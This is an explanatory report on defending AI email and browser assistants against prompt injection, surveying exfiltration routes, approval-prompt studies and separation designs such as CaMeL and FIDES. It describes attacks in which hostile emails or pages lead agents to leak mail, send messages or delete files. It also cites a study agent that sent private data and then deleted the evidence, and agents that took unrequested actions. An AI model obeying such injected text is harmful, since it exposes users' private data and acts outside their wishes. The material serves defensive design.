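The simplest way to stop an image from carrying private text to an attacker is not to load outside images in answers or drafts. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The same rule would have blocked the image leaks from Superhuman, Codex and Notion's drafts. Email users would lose little, because few replies need a picture from someone else's server.

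Blocking images isn't enough if the assistant's answer appears in an app that also loads links. PromptArmor warns that messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack show link previews, and that fetching a preview sends the same kind of request as a click. An assistant that answers through such an app can leak data as soon as its message arrives. Blocking images also has no effect on an assistant that opens web pages itself, as ChatGPT did in ShadowLeak.

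Developers therefore need a rule for addresses in general. A list of trusted sites is the natural first idea, but Superhuman's list failed because it included a domain where anyone could create a form. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's. OpenAI's method, published in January 2026, checks the exact address instead:

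1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the assistant is about to load a page or image automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the assistant loads it without asking.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the assistant to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

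If an injection makes the model add private text to an address, the crawler has almost certainly never seen the resulting address. The software can therefore stop the leak without recognising the injection or judging whether the site is reputable. Embrace The Red reports that ChatGPT also appears to accept any address the user types, for the rest of that chat.

OpenAI took almost three years to get this far. Embrace The Red reported the original leak in early 2023, and OpenAI added a first check that December. The check was missing from the macOS and iOS apps, and Embrace The Red found ways around it where it was present. OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that after Radware found another way through, OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless a well-known public index lists them or the user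 supplied them.

The model can still leak a little information through its choice of which public pages to open. OpenAI acknowledges this, according to Embrace The Red, which suggests limiting repeat visits to the same page. These leaks are much smaller than the Superhuman one, but even a little private information can be valuable.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude's tool for fetching web pages. As Willison (2026) explains, the tool could open addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches, which fixed the vulnerability but also removed an ordinary part of browsing.

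Embrace The Red also worries that developers within OpenAI might not know about the check or use it everywhere. The Codex leak, which PromptArmor reported in April 2026, three months after OpenAI published the method, suggests that this happened. An address containing someone's private emails is very unlikely to have been in a public index, so Codex probably wasn't applying the check to images.

Checking links against a public index is also awkward for email, because many email links are unique to the recipient, including those for meeting invitations, parcel tracking and unsubscribing. The index shouldn't contain these links, so the assistant has to give up on them or show a warning. OpenAI rejected strict site lists partly because frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking, but its own method could have the same effect on someone who handles many such links.

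OpenAI promises only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the web address itself. The page the assistant opens may still contain false information or an injection. The check also doesn't stop the assistant from sending mail or deleting files, or the user from clicking a link.

### Drafting without sending

An assistant that can write drafts but not send them couldn't have sent the resignation letter in OpenAI's Atlas demonstration. It also can't forward a contract while the user is away. Sending most replies takes the user one click, but the user has to be there, so the assistant can't clear a backlog of routine mail overnight.

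The software can also stop the model from choosing recipients. When the user clicks "Reply", the software uses the addresses set by that click and ignores any that the model adds, including in the blind-copy line. This prevents an injection from adding a third party to the draft, but the user has to add other legitimate recipients by hand, such as a supplier's colleague. This restriction doesn't help when the attacker is the person the user is replying to.

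Comparing two hypothetical assistants that both fully obey the same hostile email shows how much these limits achieve together. One is an extension that receives only the open thread, loads no outside images or links, and can't send email. The other is an agent that can use the whole mailbox and open any website, and acts without asking.

| | One-thread extension that cannot send | Agent with the whole mailbox and open web access |
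|---|---|---|
| When the attack can start | When the user asks for help with that thread | Whenever the agent comes across the email |
| Leak other emails | No | Yes |
| Send mail in the user's name | Only if the user sends the draft | Yes |
| Use login codes to take over accounts | No | Yes |
| Delete files | No | Yes, if the user is logged in to the storage site |
| Mislead the user | Yes | Yes |
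| Find a date in last month's mail | No | Yes |

The extension avoids nearly all the harms that researchers have demonstrated with browser agents, without needing a better model. The main drawback is that it can't search, which is a loss for anyone whose replies depend on old messages. Its limits also depend on the developer's code, and a user can't confirm from Chrome's permission warning that an extension only drafts.

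### Whether a draft is safe

A draft-only assistant still poses some danger even if it works as designed. A draft can contain private text from further down the thread, and Notion's drafting assistant could leak text through an image before the user decided whether to send anything.

Private text can also get into a draft without an attacker. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a simulation in which GPT-4 drafted replies to messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from people who managed their accounts. In fewer than 1% of cases, the drafts disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for, but the model failed to recognise about a quarter of the messages that came from someone other than the patient. Sending a parent details that are fine to share with the teenager may be a serious breach of confidentiality.

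A draft can also contain false statements. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how planted text in a PDF and in an online note made an assistant claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommend a company that doesn't exist. A wrong price or delivery date would be much easier to miss than the mistake about Gagarin. The researchers also made the assistant give an innocuous summary, so asking it to summarise a suspicious document isn't a reliable check.

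If a draft contains a link to the attacker's site, the recipient, who trusts the user, is the person most likely to click it. The software could leave links out of drafts, but many people want their assistant to include a meeting link. It could instead show each link's full address.

A draft-only assistant is safe only to the extent that the user reads what it wrote. The most encouraging evidence that users do this comes from clinics, where staff have used AI to draft replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before anyone sent them. People who have to edit a draft have to read it. But the review also found that many evaluators rated AI replies as highly as clinicians' own, and a draft that needs no correction is easier to send unread.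 The review's account of these pilots doesn't mention any attacks.

### What people notice and approve

Experiments that included attacks are less encouraging. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with AI agents that the researchers had compromised. Participants were not told that the study was about security, and each did three of nine tasks. In the email task, the agent sent private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence.

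When the only warning came at the start, people noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases across all tasks, even counting "unsure" answers. A permanent reminder beside each answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The alert helped less in the email task, raising the rate from 9.3% to 15%. The 15% probably comes from only about 20 people, so the improvement could be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the alert helped most where people could easily check the problem, as in the web search task, where the rate rose from 9.8% to 50%.

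Many of the people who missed the attack said they trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because the warnings made the product look well protected.

These participants had to notice a problem without being asked to approve a specific action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts directly. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice details into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a prompt that shows only those two things gives the user no reason to refuse.

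The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt and 12 decisions, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
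| The same information, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to help, though even with the best prompt, volunteers approved about one unsafe request in four. The advantage of spelling out the consequence over showing a full log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas someone who approves email all day might go months without seeing an unsafe request.

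In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people more like the ordinary users of an email extension. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The simulation had no attacker, but seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

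Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. A second group saw only the actions that an automatic reviewer had escalated. The reviewer escalated all seven unrequested actions, but participants in this group approved 46.1% of them.

A third group set rules in advance for sending, spending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. The rate was low because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 23 people whose rules led the agent to ask about reading private messages, 17 allowed it. A rule of "never" would have blocked the action, but few people chose it.

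These results fit older research on security warnings. According to *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a paper on approval prompts for browser agents, that research found that confirmations fail when people don't understand them, are too used to them, or get an inaccurate description of what they are approving. Such a failure is particularly bad with email, because the sender usually can't take back a sent message.

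### Automatic approval

If users approve requests carelessly, vendors can ask for approval less often. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off.

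Too many approval prompts can lead people to stop using them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched their agents more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the agent, and their available time and energy.

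Anthropic has moved quickly towards automatic approval. It introduced auto mode in its coding tool in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it available to all users in July. Auto mode became the default on most of the tool's plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

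Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Users approved 97% of permission prompts in the coding tool but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they could be critical when they had something substantial to read. In the experiment mentioned earlier, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

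This is strong evidence that a good automatic check can beat a tired person at reviewing code, but weaker evidence about email. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, and a shell command is harder to read than a short message to a colleague. An automatic check also lacks information that the user has. It can confirm that a reply to a supplier matches the request, but it may lack the context to flag the price in the draft as confidential.

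Anthropic makes an exception for email in its advice. It tells users of the Chrome extension to stay close and review what Claude does when the work involves "messages sent as you", or to consider approving each action by hand. A product could let the automatic check handle searches and filing, and ask the user to approve only the finished message, showing its recipients, links and attachments. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people would pay more attention to a prompt they saw less often. But Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions after seeing at most ten prompts, which suggests that the prompt still wouldn't be enough to rely on.

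## Designs that separate reading mail from deciding what to do

Some researchers keep email away from the model that chooses the actions, whereas an approval prompt appears only after the model has read the hostile email and chosen an action. If this separation works, an injected instruction can't add a step to the task, however persuasive it is, because the planning model never reads it. Ordinary software around the models provides this guarantee, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. However, an agent that plans without reading the email can do fewer tasks.

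### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, such as searching and sending mail. The quarantined model reads the mail but has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, carries out the privileged model's requests and stores the results.

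Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1 without seeing what VAR1 contains.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

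If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it. That model can't forward anything, though it can still write a false summary.

Willison allowed one exception to the separation. The controller may pass on the quarantined model's answer after checking that the answer is on a fixed list of categories, because a word from that list, such as "invoice", can't carry a new instruction.

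He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets email text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. A hostile email could also make the quarantined model write something that persuades the user to paste private data into a website.

### CaMeL writes the plan before opening the mail

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in the pattern. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

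Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), introduced a system called CaMeL that closes this gap by labelling data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, has a quarantined model find the address, and sends the reminder there.
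2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model returns an address, and the interpreter labels it as derived from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the user's policy already lists the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

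The planning model wrote the reminder's text, so the hostile email can't change it. The email can still supply a wrong address, which the rule is meant to catch.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. If a program takes an address from untrusted messages and then writes to that address, the software can reject the program before any tool has read a message. It also shows the planning model which sequence of steps broke the rule, so the model can try to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe programs.

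CaMeL could also improve privacy. Finding an address in an email is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's own computer. The company hosting the planning model would then receive the user's request but none of the mail, unlike the servers behind most of the extensions that Vekaria and colleagues audited.

However, someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. The DeepMind researchers say CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection partly because of this burden and the risk that users tire of approving exceptions. Willison welcomed the design as the first he had seen to claim strong guarantees, but he was nervous about asking ordinary people to think about security policies.

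### Labels for trust and for readers

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique in which software tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version for AI agents.

In FIDES, each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a model combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read the result:

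readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which each email is labelled with the people allowed to read it. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the assistant has read both messages, anything it writes can go only to people allowed to read both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. It therefore can't send Marco a reply on its own, though it could if Priya had copied him on the preview. The example involves no attacker, so the labels can also catch a mistake by the model.

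Costa and colleagues combine the labels with two rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data only to people on that data's list of readers. The first rule blocks injected actions, and the second limits what a successful injection could leak.

A simple application of the first rule would make an email assistant almost useless, because reading one message from a stranger would make the whole context untrusted and the agent couldn't send anything afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, much as Willison's controller does. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time, and the planning model can open a variable and read it. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the rules block some of its later actions.

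FIDES can also have a quarantined model answer a question, such as whether any of three emails contains a meeting request, and restrict the answer to yes or no. One bit of information is too little to contain an instruction, so the developer may decide to let the planning model act on it.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most of these designs have been through AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted attacks. In Costa and colleagues' 2025 tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. The table shows what share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking, beside the share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads:

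| Setting | Steps depend on retrieved data | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (including email and calendar) | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost about 46 percentage points in banking and Slack, where many tasks depend on retrieved data, but only 16 in the workspace setting, which is fairly encouraging for email. These figures are dated because they come from GPT-4o, an old model that often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

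Later tests found that CaMeL's security reduced the number of tasks it completed. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers' own system completed 59, though a few attacks got through. They had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an interest in the result, so 29 may be too low. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that CaMeL blocked every attack and completed far fewer tasks. With the rules about where data could go switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model, so separating the two models gave little protection against those attacks on its own.

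Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss in earlier work at up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It requires the protected agent to finish without human help, while the unprotected agent would in practice need someone to approve its consequential actions. They propose counting approvals as well as completed tasks. Even simple rules reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

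This is a good argument against an assistant that asks before every action, but a weaker one against an assistant that approves most actions automatically, as Anthropic's products increasingly do. Compared with that kind of assistant, a design like Prudentia has the benefit of a guarantee, but the user may notice only the tasks it can't finish.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed to recover some of those tasks. The agent can open an untrusted message in a temporary copy of the conversation, which it later discards. The copy returns only an answer in a fixed form, and the main conversation continues as though the agent had never read the message. The agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Those runs used other benchmarks, so the figures aren't comparable with the AgentDojo results. A hostile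 message can still make the copy return a false answer in the permitted form.

### Drafting the supplier's reply

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build a restricted agent, including the two-model pattern and plans written as code. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. One case study is an email assistant whose tasks include replying to a message with the information the sender wants.

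In the earlier example, a supplier asks which day the warehouse can take a delivery. The planning model receives only "draft a reply to this", which doesn't reveal that the supplier wants a date. It can still write a plan with branches, in which a quarantined model reads the message and chooses what the sender wants from a list: a date, a document, a confirmation, or none of these. If the answer is "a date", the software looks up the free days next week. A quarantined model then writes the reply from the message and those days, and the software addresses it to the person the user chose by clicking "Reply".

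The supplier's message can't add a recipient to this reply, start a search for contracts or forward anything, because the plan contains no such steps. At worst, it can make the software take the wrong branch of the plan.

The draft is harder to protect. CaMeL's planning model could write the reminder to Bob without reading any mail, but to write a useful reply to the supplier, a model must read the supplier's message, which can then influence every word of the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a tampered draft could hide private data in characters the user can't see, or carry a new injection to whoever receives it. The draft therefore remains untrusted even if every step of the plan was what the user wanted.

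A developer can limit the damage by giving the drafting model very little information. If it receives three free days instead of the whole calendar, it can't leak the user's medical appointments. But if the plan lets the message supply the words for a mailbox search, a hostile sender can choose what the drafting model receives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this as a weakness of relying only on a fixed plan.

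For tasks that involve many messages, such as collecting this month's invoices, one proposed design uses a separate model for each message. Each model answers only whether its message is an invoice. A hostile message can still be wrongly included, but it can't change what happens to the others.

Labels don't determine whether the finished reply is safe to send. Costa and colleagues suggest that a rule for sending messages could require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body. The reply to the supplier would pass, because the user asked for it and chose the recipient. A stricter rule, under which a message may contain only data the recipient is already allowed to read, would stop it, because the supplier isn't allowed to read the user's calendar. But a useful reply usually tells people something they couldn't look up, so the stricter rule would interrupt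 the user for most replies worth sending. The looser rule works only if the user meant to disclose whatever the reply contains, which is doubtful if the user hasn't read it.

When Costa and colleagues counted successful attacks in the benchmark, they left out those that changed only the text, without altering the agent's actions or breaking a confidentiality rule. An attack that put the wrong price in a draft would not be counted, for example. Their count of zero means that no attack took control of the agent's actions, but users of a tool that drafts replies still have to check the wording.

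### When the next step depends on the email

Sometimes the user wants an email to affect what the assistant does. In Costa and colleagues' meeting example, the user wants the assistant to add any meeting requested in the three emails to the calendar. If the quarantined model answers that the emails do request a meeting, FIDES has it extract the details and then creates the event.

If the assistant can only schedule meetings, a hostile sender can put a false meeting in the calendar but can't make the assistant do anything else. The developer could also let the assistant send out-of-office replies or forward emails. This makes it more useful, but it also gives a stranger more actions to choose from, and forwarding an email does more harm than scheduling a false meeting.

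*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges that untrusted data can still switch a program from one planned branch to another. The system also inherits a weakness in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value labelled as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. The guarantee also depends on the label-tracking software working correctly.

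No list of branches is enough if the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says. One AgentDojo task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In a run of this task described in *The LLMbda Calculus*, with CaMeL's rules off, the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. This did what the user asked, but it also gave control of the agent to whoever wrote the file. The paper reports that four independent systems had trouble with the same few cases, and treats these as a limit of information-flow control in general. Rousseau's demonstration, in which Comet deleted files after the user told it to complete tasks from email, shows the same problem.

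Prudentia lets the user endorse a particular message. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email lists ten tasks. The user marks the email as trusted once, and the agent does all ten without asking again. The user gives one approval instead of ten, but that decision matters much more. If the email also contains an instruction the user can't see, endorsing the email would make that instruction trusted too. The software should therefore show the user exactly the text that the model will read.

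### Whether a browser agent can plan ahead

The main objection to these designs is that they are too rigid for open-ended work. A browser agent normally looks at the page after each click and decides what to do next. If the planning model can't see the page, it has to prepare for every page the agent might reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building more limited agents.

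Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, argue that computer tasks are more predictable than they look. A planning model can't predict whether a cookie notice will appear, but it can write a branch in case one does. Their version of CaMeL writes a complete plan for operating a computer, and a second model uses the screen contents to select which branch to run. The plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never runs.

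They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved without the separation, the protected version solved 62 within five attempts and only 31 (28%) on the first. The first-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience, since someone who asks for an email to be sent wants it done in one attempt. The protected version also solved seven of eight tasks in Thunderbird, a mail program, within five attempts. That result is promising, but the sample is very small.

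The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

Planning ahead also didn't protect the browser agent from misleading pages. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advert as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing such notices. Two extra checks, one of the page's code and one by a second model, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

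Rules about data are also hard to apply to clicks. An email tool has a named field for the recipient, and software can check what goes into it. A click at a given point on the screen might open a message or send one, and the command doesn't show which. Foerster and colleagues left such rules out of their design for this reason. CaMeL and FIDES therefore suit an assistant that reaches the mailbox through a connector better than one that operates the webmail page.

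### What vendors have adopted

Microsoft has released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the feature in May, along with a sample program for handling untrusted email. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool also has experimental support for FIDES, which doesn't yet cover all of its tools.

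In the Agent Framework version, developers have to label each data source themselves, and the software treats anything without a label as trusted and public. A developer who forgot to label the tool that fetches mail would lose the protection for every message it returned. Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be stricter.

Google has used part of the idea in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks each action the agent proposes against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic sees only information about the proposed action, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Parker says the two-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic, and Google Cloud lists it among the protections for Chrome's auto browse.

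Chrome's planning model still reads the page, so an injection can influence what the agent proposes, and the critic has to recognise that the action is wrong. The critic is an independent check, but it doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee that a stranger's text can't add a step to the plan. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task and restricts the web addresses the model generates to known public ones. Neither Google nor Microsoft describes a finished mail assistant whose planning model never sees the mail.
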